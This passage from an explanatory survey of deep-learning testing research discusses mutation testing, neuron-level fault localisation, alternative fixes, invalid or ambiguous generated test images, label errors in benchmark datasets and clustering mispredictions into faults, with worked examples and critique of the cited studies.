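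The new rule can produce false kills because it tests thousands of images separately, and a chance difference on one image is enough. Suppose a network is as likely to misread an image as to read it correctly. Two groups of 20 runs of the unmutated program would differ enough on that image to count as a kill about once in 50 times. With 300 such images, we would expect about six false kills. Kim and colleagues suggest requiring more than one killing image, which would help if the tester first measured how many an unmutated program produces. They had not yet evaluated the rule on other networks and datasets.

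### Code, tests and the programmer

In *What Are We Really Testing in Mutation Testing for Machine Learning?*, Panichella and Liem (2021) question whether these mutants are mutants in the original sense. They argue that most pre-training mutants blur the line between production code, the program people will use, and the code that tests it. They compare training to test-driven development, in which programmers write tests first and revise the program until it passes enough of them. In this comparison, the training algorithm is the programmer, the labelled training images are the tests, and the trained network is the production code. A tool that mislabels some of the training images therefore changes the tests, whereas mutation testing is supposed to change only the program.

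By this argument, only post-training mutants clearly fit the method, since they alter the finished network. But Panichella and Liem doubt that some of them resemble any mistake the "programmer" could make, because the programmer here is a training algorithm, which follows strict procedures and will not suddenly duplicate a layer. They also question what it means for a network to be close to the correct version. A perfect score on the training data is undesirable because it usually means that the network has overfitted, and even a perfect score on the test data would not guarantee the behaviour people want.

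Someone who accepts the human-mistake definition can answer the point about production code. People wrote the training program and collected the data, so a wrong label is a defect in something they made, whatever part the label plays in training. The question about closeness is harder to answer. Changing one character of ordinary code is a small change, but a slightly different learning rate can alter every weight in a network. Ahmed and colleagues cite the criticism and conclude that the old hypotheses need new evidence, which their experiment was meant to supply.

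### How closely mutants resemble real faults

Ahmed and colleagues had a repaired program for each of their 86 faults. They made mutants from the repaired version and checked whether the images that exposed a mutant also exposed the real fault. They used DeepCrime to make pre-training mutants, a median of 153 per fault, and DeepMutation++, a successor to DeepMutation, to make post-training ones. They ran DeepMutation++ with its default settings and again with increasingly drastic changes. They trained the original, faulty and pre-training mutant programs five times each.

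An image's killing probability for a mutant is the share of the five runs in which the original network classifies the image correctly and the mutant does not. The real fault has killing probabilities too, calculated in the same way. If *M*(*t*) and *F*(*t*) are the killing probabilities of image *t* for the mutant and the fault, the two measures of realism are

coupling strength = Σ min(*M*(*t*), *F*(*t*)) / Σ *M*(*t*)

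and

behavioural similarity = Σ min(*M*(*t*), *F*(*t*)) / Σ max(*M*(*t*), *F*(*t*)),

with each sum taken over all the test images. Suppose three images have killing probabilities of 1.0, 0.4 and 0 for the mutant, and 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 for the fault. The smaller values add up to 1.0, the mutant's to 1.4 and the larger values to 2.8. Coupling strength is 0.71, so most of what exposes the mutant also exposes the fault. Similarity is only 0.36, because the third image exposes the fault and not the mutant.

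Pre-training mutants had the highest median coupling strength for 56 of the 86 faults and the highest median similarity for 64, counting ties, which Ahmed and colleagues awarded to them. Most kinds of pre-training mutant had a median coupling strength above 0.5, and the best reached about 0.6. But their median similarity ranged only from about 0.15 to 0.25, so even a typical pre-training mutant shares only a small part of a real fault's behaviour. Mutants resembled faults in the data less than they resembled faults in the program. Earlier studies found that post-training mutants were about 60 to 150 times faster to make because they need no retraining.

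Some of the overlap may have nothing to do with faults, because two runs of the original program would also disagree on some images, mostly difficult ones. Those images will tend to have positive killing probabilities for any mutant and any fault. Comparing each fault with extra runs of the original program would show how much overlap to expect from chance and difficulty alone. Correcting for that overlap would affect the absolute values more than the ranking of the two methods, unless one method's mutants fail mainly on difficult images.

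In at least four of the 86 cases, the faulty and repaired programs both classified every test input correctly. A programmer would still call the mistake in such a case a fault, just as the shop's wrong comparison is a fault even before anyone spends exactly £50. The mistake is harder to classify under Humbatova and co-authors' definition, because the network does not seem inadequate.

### Blaming neurons

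Another group of researchers looks for the fault inside the trained network. Eniser, Gerasimou and Sen (2019), in *DeepFault*, adapted the method that ranks lines of code by how often they run in failing tests. For each neuron, DeepFault counts how often the neuron is active when the network answers correctly and when it answers wrongly. One of its three scores, called Tarantula, is

(*a*ₓ / *x*) / (*a*ₓ / *x* + *a*ᵥ / *v*),

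where *x* is the number of wrong answers, *v* the number of right ones, and *a*ₓ and *a*ᵥ are how many of each occurred while the neuron was active. In the invented digit classifier, *x* is 200 and *v* is 9,800. If a neuron is active for 150 of the wrong answers and 2,450 of the right ones, its score is 0.75 / (0.75 + 0.25), or 0.75. A neuron that is active equally often in both cases scores 0.5.

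Eniser and colleagues select the highest-scoring neurons as probably "undertrained", meaning that their weights need more adjustment. They look for a group of neurons rather than one broken neuron, because a network's answer depends on many neurons together. As a check, they slightly alter correctly classified images to make the selected neurons more active. The network often misclassifies the altered images, and they conclude that the selected neurons contribute to its poor performance.

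The experiment suggests that these neurons influence the answers, but it is weaker evidence that something is wrong with them. Suppose the classifier misreads barred 7s because the training data contained hardly any. A neuron that responds to short horizontal strokes may be active for most of these images and so score high, but its weights could be just what correct training on that data produces. Under the human-mistake definition, any fault lies in how the developers collected the data. The method also selects some neurons in every network that makes errors, whether or not anyone made a mistake. Its ranking may still help with repairs, since adjusting the right neurons could correct the answers even if nobody knows why they were wrong.

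### Many cures for one fault

Even a fault in the training program may have more than one fix. In *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems*, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2025) looked for alternative fixes for 22 faults, 13 artificial and nine real. Starting from the faulty program, they changed one setting at a time, trained each new version ten times and continued from the most accurate versions for up to 48 hours. They counted a version as an alternative fix if it performed at least as well on average as the known fix.

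A search for alternative fixes found an average of 69 for each artificial fault and 28 for each real one, though it found none for four of the 22 faults. In one digit classifier, badly chosen starting weights had cut accuracy from 99% to 11%. The search found 291 other configurations for it that did at least as well as the original. For the real faults, the alternatives differed from the known fix in about six settings on average.

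The choice of which fix to compare against affects how well fault localisation tools appear to work. Kim and colleagues measured each tool's recall, the proportion of a fix's changed settings that the tool had named. They first compared each tool's output with the known fix alone, then with whichever fix best matched that output.

| Tool | Recall with the known fix | Recall with the best-matching fix |
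|---|---|---|
| DeepFD | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Neuralint | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| UMLAUT | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| DeepDiagnosis | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4 | 0.84 | 0.91 |

Accepting more correct answers can't lower a tool's recall, so the size of the change is more informative than its direction. DeepFD's recall doubled, so many of the "wrong" locations it had reported belonged to a combination of changes that would have worked. GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, did best on both measures. It gave about six or seven suggestions per program, which favours recall, and some of the real faults may have been in its training data, since they came from public Stack Overflow posts.

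The repair results show even more clearly that a network can be improved without finding its fault. GPT-4's median repair improved the network as much as the known fix did. But for artificial faults, which the researchers had planted, repairs by GPT-4 and two related models contained on average only 18% of the kinds of change in the known fix. These repairs usually restored the network's performance without undoing the planted mistake.

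When researchers plant a fault, there is still a true answer to what went wrong, because they have a record of what they changed. The 291 alternatives show only that nobody could find that answer by asking which change makes the network better. The same is true of some ordinary software, where a programmer can often correct an output by changing the code in any one of several places.

Real faults seldom come with such a record. People can recognise some of them, such as a mislabelled image or a script that discards half of the 7s, without measuring accuracy. But a learning rate of 0.01 may count as a mistake only because 0.001 gave a better network. If changing the batch size would have worked equally well, there seems to be no fact about which setting was faulty, and it would be more accurate to say that the combination was poor. This matters for the human-mistake definition because hyperparameters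 were the largest category among the 86 faults that Ahmed and colleagues sorted.

The choice of filter also matters. Both teams drew on the DeepFD team's collection of 58 faulty programs. Ahmed and colleagues kept 25 of them. Kim and colleagues kept nine, after discarding programs that did not match the original report, that they could not reproduce, or whose repair brought no statistically significant improvement. Kim and colleagues therefore rejected some programs that Ahmed and colleagues studied as real faults.

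### Diagnosing an unfamiliar program

Several tools try to infer a developer's mistake from measures recorded during training, such as the loss and accuracy after each epoch (one pass through the training data). They learn which patterns in these measures accompany which faults. Jahan (2026), in *Evaluation-Strategy Gap in Fault Diagnosis of Deep Learning Programs*, tested whether such patterns carry over to new programs. She planted faults in 38 programs from Stack Overflow and collected 5,542 records of training runs. A simple classifier's task was to identify, from the first five epochs, whether the fault was in the layers, the hyperparameters, the loss function or the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights).

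The classifier achieved a balanced accuracy of 0.469 when its training data included other runs of the same program, compared with 0.25 for guessing. Balanced accuracy is the average accuracy across the fault types, so common types do not dominate it. When Jahan held out whole programs from the training data, the classifier's score fell to 0.279, with a margin of uncertainty that included the 0.25 expected from guessing. DeepFD and DEFault, two existing tools that use more complex classifiers, fell from above 0.65 to about 0.32.

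The classifiers had apparently learned to recognise programs. From the same measurements, Jahan could identify which of the 38 programs a run came from 62% of the time, compared with less than 3% by guessing. In a version of the task with six fault types, she shuffled the fault labels within each program so that they no longer matched the faults, and median accuracy fell only from 0.47 to 0.41. A classifier can reach that accuracy by learning which fault labels are common in each program.

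Some symptoms did carry over to unfamiliar programs. Jahan could still detect runs whose loss exploded, and in 96% of those runs it exploded in the first epoch. It seems much easier to tell that training has gone badly wrong than to tell which mistake caused it. Her results cover only planted faults, and real ones may have more or less obvious effects. The results are consistent with GPT-4's success at naming faults, because GPT-4 had each program's code, where a developer's mistake is sometimes visible, while these classifiers had only the mistake's effects on training.

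## 2020 to 2026: Generated inputs that may have no right answer

Researchers who plant faults or rank suspicious neurons still identify a network's wrong answers by comparing them with labels. This works if people have labelled the images. When a program generates the images, some may show nothing that anyone could label, so no answer is right.

Ordinary programs guard against such inputs with preconditions, which are requirements an input must meet. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) gives the example of a square-root function, which should raise an error when given a negative number. A classifier usually has no such check and accepts any grid of numbers of the right size, so a network trained to name animals will label even a photograph of a car as an animal.

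Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, put the difference formally. An ordinary component that takes *n* numbers and returns *m* numbers has a specification

*S* : ℝⁿ → ℝᵐ ∪ {*e*},

where *e* is the error response for invalid inputs. A network is a function from ℝⁿ to ℝᵐ, usually with nothing that corresponds to *e*. If a test generator turns a labelled 5 into a grey smear, the network will still return a digit. If that digit is not 5, the generator reports a failure.

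### Three ways to make a test image

The simplest generators change pixels. DLFuzz starts from an image that the network classifies correctly and adds noise chosen to make a wrong answer more likely and to raise neuron coverage. DeepXplore also works this way. Because these tools only alter existing images, they leave most possible inputs untested. A working camera would also seldom produce the noise they add.

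Sinvad instead uses a generative model, a network trained to produce images like those in its training data. One kind, the variational autoencoder, has an encoder that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and a decoder that turns the list back into an image. The set of all possible lists is the model's latent space. Sinvad repeatedly adds a random amount to one number in the list and decodes the result, searching for an image that the network under test gets wrong. The new image can differ from the original in nearly every pixel and still look like a digit, because the decoder was trained to produce digits.

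DeepJanus edits a description of the image. It converts a handwritten digit into curves, moves their control points, and redraws the digit. This keeps the background clean and the strokes smooth, but it requires a good way to describe the images, which Riccio and Tonella could not find for general photographs.

### Valid, realistic and correctly labelled

Riccio and Tonella define an input as valid if a person who knows the domain can recognise it as part of that domain and confidently give it one of the domain's labels. The definition used in DeepConcolic required only that an image be close to a labelled one.

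An image can be valid without being realistic. A digitally altered dog may look very strange and still be recognisable as a dog. A valid image can also have a different label from its seed. If a generator closes the lower loop of a 5, the result may be a valid 6.

Suppose a generator reports 1,000 failures for the invented digit classifier. People recognise a digit in 800 of the images, and in 600 of those 800 it is still the seed's digit. The 200 unrecognisable images have no right answer, so the classifier cannot be wrong about them. The other 200 show a different digit from the seed. If a 5 has become a 6, the classifier is right to answer "6" and wrong to answer "3", but the image needs a new label before the generator can tell these cases apart. Only 600 of the 1,000 therefore count as failures, unless someone relabels the 200 changed digits and finds more.

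### What people saw

Riccio and Tonella measured both kinds of loss. They tested the generators DeepXplore, DLFuzz, Sinvad, DeepJanus and Feature Perturbations, which like Sinvad uses a generative model, on images from MNIST, SVHN (digits cropped from photographs of house numbers) and ImageNet. Each tool made 100 misclassified images for each of the two digit collections and 20 for ImageNet. They did not run DeepJanus on ImageNet. To keep the experiment manageable, they started every digit test from an image of a 5 and every ImageNet test from an image of a pizza.

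Riccio and Tonella recruited 220 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. Two people judged each image. For MNIST and SVHN, they chose a digit or answered that the image did not show one. For ImageNet, they chose between the original class, the network's answer, some other real object and no real object. Each survey included an easy question to catch careless answers. Riccio and Tonella dropped the images on which the two judges disagreed, at most 7% for any tool on MNIST but 24% to 32% on SVHN.

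The table shows what percentage of the remaining images people judged valid, and what percentage of those valid images kept the seed's label.

| Generator | MNIST: valid | MNIST: label kept | SVHN: valid | SVHN: label kept | ImageNet: valid | ImageNet: label kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 81 | 92 | 77 | 79 | 90 | 94 |
| DLFuzz | 100 | 99 | 96 | 50 | 100 | 95 |
| Sinvad | 100 | 58 | 90 | 9 | 60 | 83 |
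| Feature Perturbations | 99 | 54 | 81 | 46 | 100 | 100 |
| DeepJanus | 100 | 93 | 61 | 9 | not run | not run |

Sinvad's results on SVHN show how much the second check matters. The judges agreed on 74 of its 100 reported failures. They saw a digit in 67, but still saw a 5 in only about six. These generators accidentally changed the labels of images, something Tramèr and colleagues had done on purpose.

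Riccio and Tonella suspect that Sinvad did badly because it does not keep the generative model's internal values within the range seen in training. DeepJanus had trouble with SVHN because its description of digits suits white strokes on black, not coloured photographs. DLFuzz's result is harder to explain, because it changes its seeds so slightly that people could nearly always read a digit, yet half of its valid SVHN images did not keep their original label. Some SVHN photographs are blurred or include a neighbouring digit, so people might have misread the originals too. The results do not include how often people misread unaltered photographs, which would have settled this.

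The ImageNet figures rest on very few images. The judges agreed about only ten of Sinvad's images, and Sinvad's 83% is five images out of six. The study used one seed class per collection, so it cannot show whether an 8 or a photograph of a dog would keep its label as often. It shows that the loss can be very large and that the ranking of generators changes between collections.

### Programs that check validity

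Having two people look at every generated image is slow, so Riccio and Tonella also tested two automatic validators. Both use a variational autoencoder trained on the same images as the classifier. The autoencoder usually reconstructs images similar to its training data accurately and other images poorly. A validator can therefore reject an image if its reconstruction differs from the original by more than a set threshold, but that threshold is difficult to choose.

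SelfOracle, which Tonella and three other researchers had developed for self-driving cars, sets this threshold from the training images alone. It fits a gamma distribution to their reconstruction errors, and the tester then chooses an acceptable rate of false alarms. At a rate of 1%, the threshold is the error that only 1% of ordinary images should exceed. Riccio and Tonella chose a rate of 0.01%.

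The other validator, which Dola and colleagues built, also needs a set of images that clearly do not belong. For MNIST, they used FashionMNIST, a collection of small grey pictures of clothes. They tried a range of thresholds and kept the one with the highest F-measure,

*F* = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*),

where *P* is the share of rejected images that really are clothes and *R* is the share of clothes that the validator rejects. The best threshold gave an *F* of 0.99. It wrongly rejected 0.3% of the digits and accepted 1.4% of the clothes. But telling a digit from a shoe is easy, and success at it doesn't show that the threshold is right for a slightly noisy digit.

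Riccio and Tonella report that the two validators accepted 84% of the generated images. This average gives the three collections equal weight, although ImageNet supplied only 80 of the 1,080 images. Counting every image equally gives 78%.

Riccio and Tonella also report that the validators agreed with people 78% of the time, which they call a good match. That seems generous, because people judged most of the images valid, and a program that accepted everything would have agreed with them 88% of the time, averaged in the same way. Of the 95 images that both human judges called invalid, Dola and colleagues' validator caught 40 and SelfOracle caught 29. Most of these were SVHN images from DeepJanus, and the validators rejected nearly all of that tool's SVHN images, valid or not. On ImageNet, both validators accepted every image, including some from Sinvad that people saw as incoherent patches.

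The validators measure how closely an image resembles the training data, while people look for something they can name. DLFuzz adds faint noise to the completely black background of MNIST digits. People accepted all of the DLFuzz digits on which they agreed, but Dola and colleagues' validator accepted only 37% of DLFuzz's MNIST images. Neither validator checks labels, and both accepted all of Sinvad's SVHN images, though few still showed a 5.

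Dola and colleagues had earlier applied their validator to tests from DeepXplore, DLFuzz and DeepConcolic on eight digit classifiers. It rejected 42% of the tests on average, including every test from DeepConcolic. But people later recognised many digits that this validator rejected, so much of the 42% may be unusual but readable images.

Dola and colleagues found that tests rejected by their validator can raise coverage. For one small MNIST network, the DeepXplore tests that passed the validator activated 38.5% of the neurons, while the full set activated 55.8%. Across every network, tool and coverage criterion, the rejected tests had equal or higher coverage than the accepted ones in 72% of comparisons. A third of these comparisons involved DeepConcolic, which had no accepted tests. Without it, the share in their tables falls to about 60%, including a few ties at zero. Even so, optimizing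 for coverage does not discourage a generator from producing images unlike the training data, and may favor them.

They then added the validator's score to the quantity that DeepXplore tries to maximise. The new version produced 5.6 times as many tests that the validator accepted for MNIST, and 1.6 times as many for SVHN. The same validator guided the search and judged the results, so the increase shows that the search worked, but not that people could read more of the images.

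### Unusual inputs

Researchers call an input out-of-distribution if it is unlike the data on which the network trained. Some would exclude such inputs from testing even if people can label them. Berend, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Cats are not fish*, argue that a network has no statistical guarantee outside its training distribution. A wrong answer there may reflect a lack of training data rather than a weakness in the model, and testing tools that report thousands of errors do not separate the two. In their study of 42 networks and 1.2 million test inputs, retraining that took the distribution into account outperformed retraining that ignored it by up to 21.5%.

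That is a reason to choose retraining images carefully, although the "up to" figure is only the best case. The other errors can still be harmful. The distinction also concerns causes. A lack of training data can be a fault if a competent developer would have collected more, as with the steering network trained without images of fog.

Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella (2022), in *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity*, describe a system that looks for cancer in ultrasound images, an example that makes the harm of excluding unusual inputs clearer. The first image shows a patient with an implant, which was rare in the training data. The image is out-of-distribution, but a doctor can read it, so the system should ask one. A second image is ordinary but doesn't contain enough information for anyone to decide, so the system should report a probability. A third is not an ultrasound image at all,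 so the system should refuse to answer. Weiss and colleagues point out that Dola and colleagues' use of "invalid" covers inputs like the first, which clearly belong to one class. A tester who used that definition would discard the image of the patient with the implant.

Testers of ordinary software deliberately look for unusual inputs, because programmers are more likely to have overlooked them. The same argument applies to networks, and Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2021), in *Exposing Previously Undetectable Faults in Deep Neural Networks*, give evidence that testing only inputs close to a seed input misses faults. Their method, Feature Perturbations, uses a generative network to draw a new picture of a chosen class. It then adds small amounts to the outputs of the generator's early layers, which tend to control features such as an object's shape and position, until the classifier gives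 a particular wrong answer.

To check that their method reveals faults, Dunn and colleagues planted some. They trained one classifier on photographs labelled "palace" if the sky was clear and "castle" if it was cloudy, whatever the building. When they altered pictures of palaces until this network answered "castle", the sky had visibly clouded over in 67% of them. In the opposite direction, it had cleared in 73%. A test that allows only invisible pixel changes could not have shown this reliance on the sky, because a change in the weather is visible. The method did less well with a network that told mugs from cups by the side the handle was on, where only about 15% of the tests showed the fault. Dunn and colleagues judged the pictures themselves, so these figures may be somewhat biased towards finding the faults.

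They also tested a leading ImageNet classifier in which they had planted nothing. They gave images that fooled it to two networks trained to withstand small pixel changes. These networks correctly classified 56% and 53% of the images made by small pixel changes, but only 27% and 24% of those made by Feature Perturbations. Training against small pixel changes apparently did not fix most of the failures caused by Feature Perturbations.

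Changed labels could explain part of that gap. Dunn and colleagues cite their own earlier study, in which people thought that about 80% of the generated images kept their label. If the other 20% all counted as errors, removing them would raise the 27% to about 34%, still well below 56%. Riccio and Tonella later tested the same method and found that far fewer digit images kept their label, 54% and 46%, although all 20 pizza images did.

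Dunn and colleagues say that their images need not be realistic, because a classifier that recognises an odd-looking palace and then changes its answer because of added clouds is relying on the wrong thing. This seems right, and it undermines the idea that only natural-looking images can reveal a fault. It doesn't quite justify out-of-distribution tests, since their images come from a model of the training data. An image that nobody can label should be left out because no answer to it is wrong, but an unusual image with an obvious label can expose a wrong answer. How much that error matters depends on whether the system will ever receive similar images.

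### BayesWarp

A generator can also avoid the question of labels by counting every changed answer as a failure. Duan, Che and Yang (2026) introduced one such generator, BayesWarp, in *Testing Neural Networks via Bayesian-Guided Exploration of Decision Landscapes*. It finds the parts of a seed image that most influence the network's answer, draws boxes around them that cover up to 60% of the image, and changes the pixels inside. After each change, it updates a statistical prediction of which change to try next. It records a failure whenever the network's answer differs from its answer to the seed. By this count, every seed from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet led to at least one failure within 10,000 attempts, as did between a third and a half of the MNIST seeds.

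Following earlier testing studies, Duan and colleagues describe these failures as violations of stability rather than correctness, which lets them avoid claiming that the new answer is wrong. But they also say the failures reflect "excessive sensitivity", and a change of answer is excessive only if the old answer is still correct for the image.

The BayesWarp paper uses two measures of how close the generated images are to the originals. One compares the two sets of images as groups. The other compares each image with its seed using CLIP, a network that represents the content of a picture as a list of numbers. On MNIST, the typical CLIP similarity was about 0.90 out of a maximum of 1. Neither measure can establish that a 5 is still a 5, since a 5 and a 6 in the same handwriting may look very similar. BayesWarp concentrates its changes in the regions that most influence the network's answer.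 If the network has learned its task well, those regions will include the strokes people use to tell digits apart, so BayesWarp's images particularly need to be checked by people.

### Inputs with more than one right answer

Even an image that everyone recognises as a digit may have no single right label. Weiss and colleagues call an image *x* truly ambiguous if

*P*(*c* | *x*) > 0 for more than one class *c*.

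Here *P*(*c* | *x*) is the probability that *x* belongs to class *c*, given everything a perfectly trained expert could see in it. It does not measure how certain a particular network is. Taken literally, the definition covers an image that one expert in a thousand would read differently, so anyone who applies it has to choose a threshold below which to ignore a probability.

Suppose six people out of ten read a scrawl as a 4 and the rest read it as a 9. If the test set records only "4", a classifier's answer of "9" counts as a misprediction, even though four of the ten people would agree with it. More training data would not help, because the image doesn't contain enough information to settle which digit it is.

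Such images seem to be rare in MNIST. Weiss and colleagues ranked its 10,000 test images by the entropy of a classifier's probabilities,

*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*,

where *pᵢ* is the probability that the classifier gives to class *i*. Entropy is 0 when the classifier is certain and 1 when it is evenly split between two classes. From the 300 images with the highest entropy, they picked out the 18 that looked most ambiguous to them, and thought only a few of those clearly so. The classifier was uncertain about many of the others even though a person would not be.

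Ambiguity may be a bigger problem for generated images. Many generators search for images where a network's answer changes from one class to another. A poor network's answer may change among images that anyone can label, so the search will find real failures, but a nearly perfect network's answer should change only where people would hesitate too. Riccio and Tonella mention an earlier experiment of theirs that fits this reasoning, in which generated failures were more likely to be invalid for a good network than for a poor one. Reported failures would then be less trustworthy for better networks, which developers are more likely to use.

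Weiss and colleagues built AmbiGuess, a generator that makes ambiguous images and labels them with probabilities. They used it to test 16 supervisors, which are programs meant to flag inputs a network will probably get wrong. The supervisors that were best at flagging ambiguous images did worse on invalid, out-of-distribution and adversarial ones, and vice versa. This is good evidence that ambiguity is a separate problem and that one automatic check is unlikely to catch everything.

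### Wrong labels

The labels in ordinary test sets can also be wrong. *Oracle Issues in Machine Learning and Where to Find Them* (Liem and Panichella, 2020) applies differential testing to the labels. If none of several accurate networks predicts an image's label, the label may be wrong. Liem and Panichella ran four well-known networks on the 50,000 ImageNet images that researchers commonly use for testing. For 2,269 images, or 4.5%, the official label was not among any network's five most probable answers.

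They used entropy to sort these cases. High entropy in all four networks suggested that the image showed no clear object. One photograph labelled "kneepad" was a blank white patch after the standard cropping step. Low entropy and agreement among the networks suggested that an object other than the labelled one was more prominent. All four networks classified a picture labelled "bucket" as a baseball with high confidence. The networks also often classified images labelled "laptop" as "notebook", since ImageNet treats these as separate classes.

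A count of mispredictions would include all three cases as failures. The blank kneepad is better described as a fault in the cropping step, and the laptop as a fault in the list of classes. The picture of the bucket contains two things. Nobody would fix any of them by adjusting the network's weights. But the 2,269 images are only candidates, because four networks trained on the same photographs can also share a mistake.

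In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used a trained network's probabilities to flag suspicious labels in ten standard collections of images, text and sound, then had people check them. For most collections, they showed every flagged item to five people, and for the largest they checked a sample. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three of the five agreed with it. Only about half of the flagged labels were wrong, so the network's disagreement alone was weak evidence of an error.

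"Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks" estimated that an average of at least 3.3% of labels were wrong across ten datasets. The figure is a minimum because people checked only the labels that a program had flagged. The rate was 0.15% for MNIST, 0.54% for CIFAR-10 and 5.83% for ImageNet. Of the 2,916 errors in ImageNet, 1,428 had a clear correction. For the other 1,488, people saw both suggested objects, saw neither, or could not agree. About half of the ImageNet labels counted as wrong therefore had no single right label to replace them.

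If the invented classifier's test set had MNIST's rate of label errors, 15 of its 10,000 labels would be wrong, and these could cause at most 15 of the 200 mispredictions. But if a better classifier had only 20 mispredictions, wrong labels might cause most of them, and its developers would learn little by trying to remove those mispredictions.

Wrong labels can also hide failures. Northcutt and colleagues found that, on mislabelled images, larger networks matched the original, wrong labels more often than smaller networks did, and the corrected labels less often. The larger networks had apparently learned the labellers' habitual mistakes, which a test set with the same mistakes counts as correct.

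## 2021 to 2026: A fault as a group of failures with one cause

Even if every image is correctly labeled, a tester cannot tell from the number of mispredictions whether the invented generator's 150 misread barred 7s reflect one problem or many. In *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021) estimated the number of problems by grouping similar mispredictions and counting the groups. They argue that testers of networks should aim, as testers of ordinary software do, to expose as many distinct faults as possible rather than to cause as many failures as possible.

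### From mispredictions to clusters

The method first runs the network on its training and test images and collects every image it misclassifies. VGG-16, a separate network trained on ImageNet photographs, then turns each of these images into 512 numbers that reflect features such as shapes and colours. Aghababaeyan and colleagues add two more numbers, one for the image's true class and one for the network's wrong answer. Two similar-looking 4s are therefore further apart if the network classified one as a 9 and the other as a 6.

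Grouping algorithms work poorly on lists of 514 numbers, because the images are spread too thinly. A program called UMAP shortens the lists and is designed to keep similar images close together. Another program, HDBSCAN, then makes each dense group of images a cluster. It does not need the number of clusters in advance, and it leaves isolated images unclustered.

Each cluster counts as one fault, and a test set detects that fault if it contains at least one image from the cluster. Suppose the 200 mispredictions of the invented digit classifier form 12 clusters, with 20 images left over, so the estimate is 12 faults. A test set with 30 of the mispredictions, all from two clusters, detects two faults, while a test set with ten mispredictions from eight clusters detects eight.

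Aghababaeyan and colleagues applied the method to five types of network and four collections of images:

| Network and images | Mispredicted test images | Clusters | Mispredicted test images left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, MNIST | 1,215 | 85 | 58 |
| LeNet-1, MNIST | 1,542 | 137 | 72 |
| LeNet-4, FashionMNIST | 1,157 | 141 | 101 |
| 12-layer network, CIFAR-10 | 1,707 | 187 | 56 |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 1,384 | 177 | 78 |
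| LeNet-5, SVHN | 3,009 | 147 | 213 |

A network with more errors does not always have more clusters. Including training images, LeNet-5 misclassified 9,270 MNIST images and the 12-layer network misclassified 2,880 CIFAR-10 images, yet the 12-layer network had more than twice as many clusters. The MNIST networks were also unusually weak. This LeNet-5 classified about 88% of test images correctly, compared with 98.68% for the one in the coverage study by Chen and colleagues. A network that accurate would leave far fewer misclassified images to group.

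### Do the images in a cluster share a cause?

To check this, Aghababaeyan and colleagues took the ten largest clusters of each CIFAR-10 network. For each cluster, they retrained the network on its original training images plus 85% of the cluster, then tested it on the other 15%. They repeated this five times with different random splits. If the images in a cluster fail for the same reason, training on most of them should correct the rest.

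The retrained 12-layer networks were right on an average of 67% of the held-out images from the same cluster and 28% of the images in other clusters. For ResNet20, the figures were 69% and 30%. Accuracy on these images was zero before retraining, since the clusters contain only mispredictions.

The improvement on other clusters may not mean much, because any new training run is likely to correct some errors by chance. The gap between 67% and 28% is better evidence, because it shows that training on some images in a cluster helps with the others, which makes a cluster a useful unit for repair. But similar images with the same true class would probably help one another whatever caused the original errors. The held-out images may also have included some training images, which the retraining used again. Aghababaeyan and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment validates their count of faults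 only indirectly.

Planted faults would give a more direct test. Researchers could discard half of the 7s from one training set, mislabel some of the 3s in another, and check whether each fault produced its own cluster.

### Diverse test sets

The purpose of counting clusters was to find out which test sets reveal the most faults. Aghababaeyan and colleagues were mainly interested in geometric diversity, which measures how widely a set of images is spread out. If *V* is a table with one row of VGG-16 numbers for each image in the set *S*, then

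*G*(*S*) = det(*V V*ᵀ),

where *V*ᵀ is the same table with rows and columns swapped, and det is the determinant. The result is the squared volume of the shape whose edges are the rows of *V*. Suppose two images have the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1). They point in different directions, and *G* is 1. If the second row is (0.8, 0.6), the two images are more alike and *G* falls to 0.36. Two identical images give 0. The calculation does not involve the network under test, so a tester can use it before running or labelling anything.

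For each of the six combinations in the table, the team drew 60 random test sets at each of five sizes, from 100 to 1,000 images. They calculated the correlation between each measure and the number of clusters each set reached. Geometric diversity had a statistically significant positive correlation in all 30 cases. Of the seven coverage criteria, *k*-multisection coverage did best, with such a correlation in five cases. Neuron coverage had one in two cases, and one form of surprise coverage had none. This fits the earlier finding that coverage is a poor guide to errors on natural images.

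Geometric diversity has a consistent but modest advantage. On MNIST, FashionMNIST and the 12-layer network, its correlations were between 0.25 and 0.39, so a more diverse test set often reached fewer clusters than a less diverse one. The correlations are also surprisingly uniform. Each is based on only 60 test sets, so chance should move it by about 0.12 either way, and about a third of correlations with a true value near 0.3 would normally miss significance. None of these did, so it would be worth having another team repeat the experiment.

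A bigger concern is that Aghababaeyan and colleagues used the same VGG-16 features to measure a test set's diversity and to build the fault clusters. A set that is widely spread in those features will tend to reach more of the clusters, whether or not the clusters have separate causes. They checked a related possibility by clustering all the test images, including the correctly classified ones, and found that sets that reached more of these clusters did not reach more fault clusters. This is reassuring, but a stronger check would measure diversity with one feature extractor and build the clusters with another.

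It is also unclear how much the clusters add to a simple count of mispredictions when the test set is small. The 12-layer network gets about 17 images wrong in a random set of 100. With 187 clusters, few of those 17 would share a cluster unless some clusters were very large, so the number of faults should be close to the number of mispredictions. Yet Aghababaeyan and colleagues report no significant correlation between diversity and the misprediction rate in preliminary experiments. The cluster sizes would help to explain this.

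### What the count depends on

VGG-16 learned its features from colour photographs, and they may not be the features that make a digit hard to read. Suppose the developers' loading script discards half of the 7s. Some of the misread 7s will be slanted and others barred, and the classifier may read them as 1s, 2s or 9s. Since the clusters depend on appearance and on the wrong answer, this one line of code would probably produce several clusters, which would count as several faults. A single cluster can also combine failures with different causes. For example, a cluster of 4s misread as 9s might contain wrong labels, ambiguous scrawls and clear 4s in a rare style.

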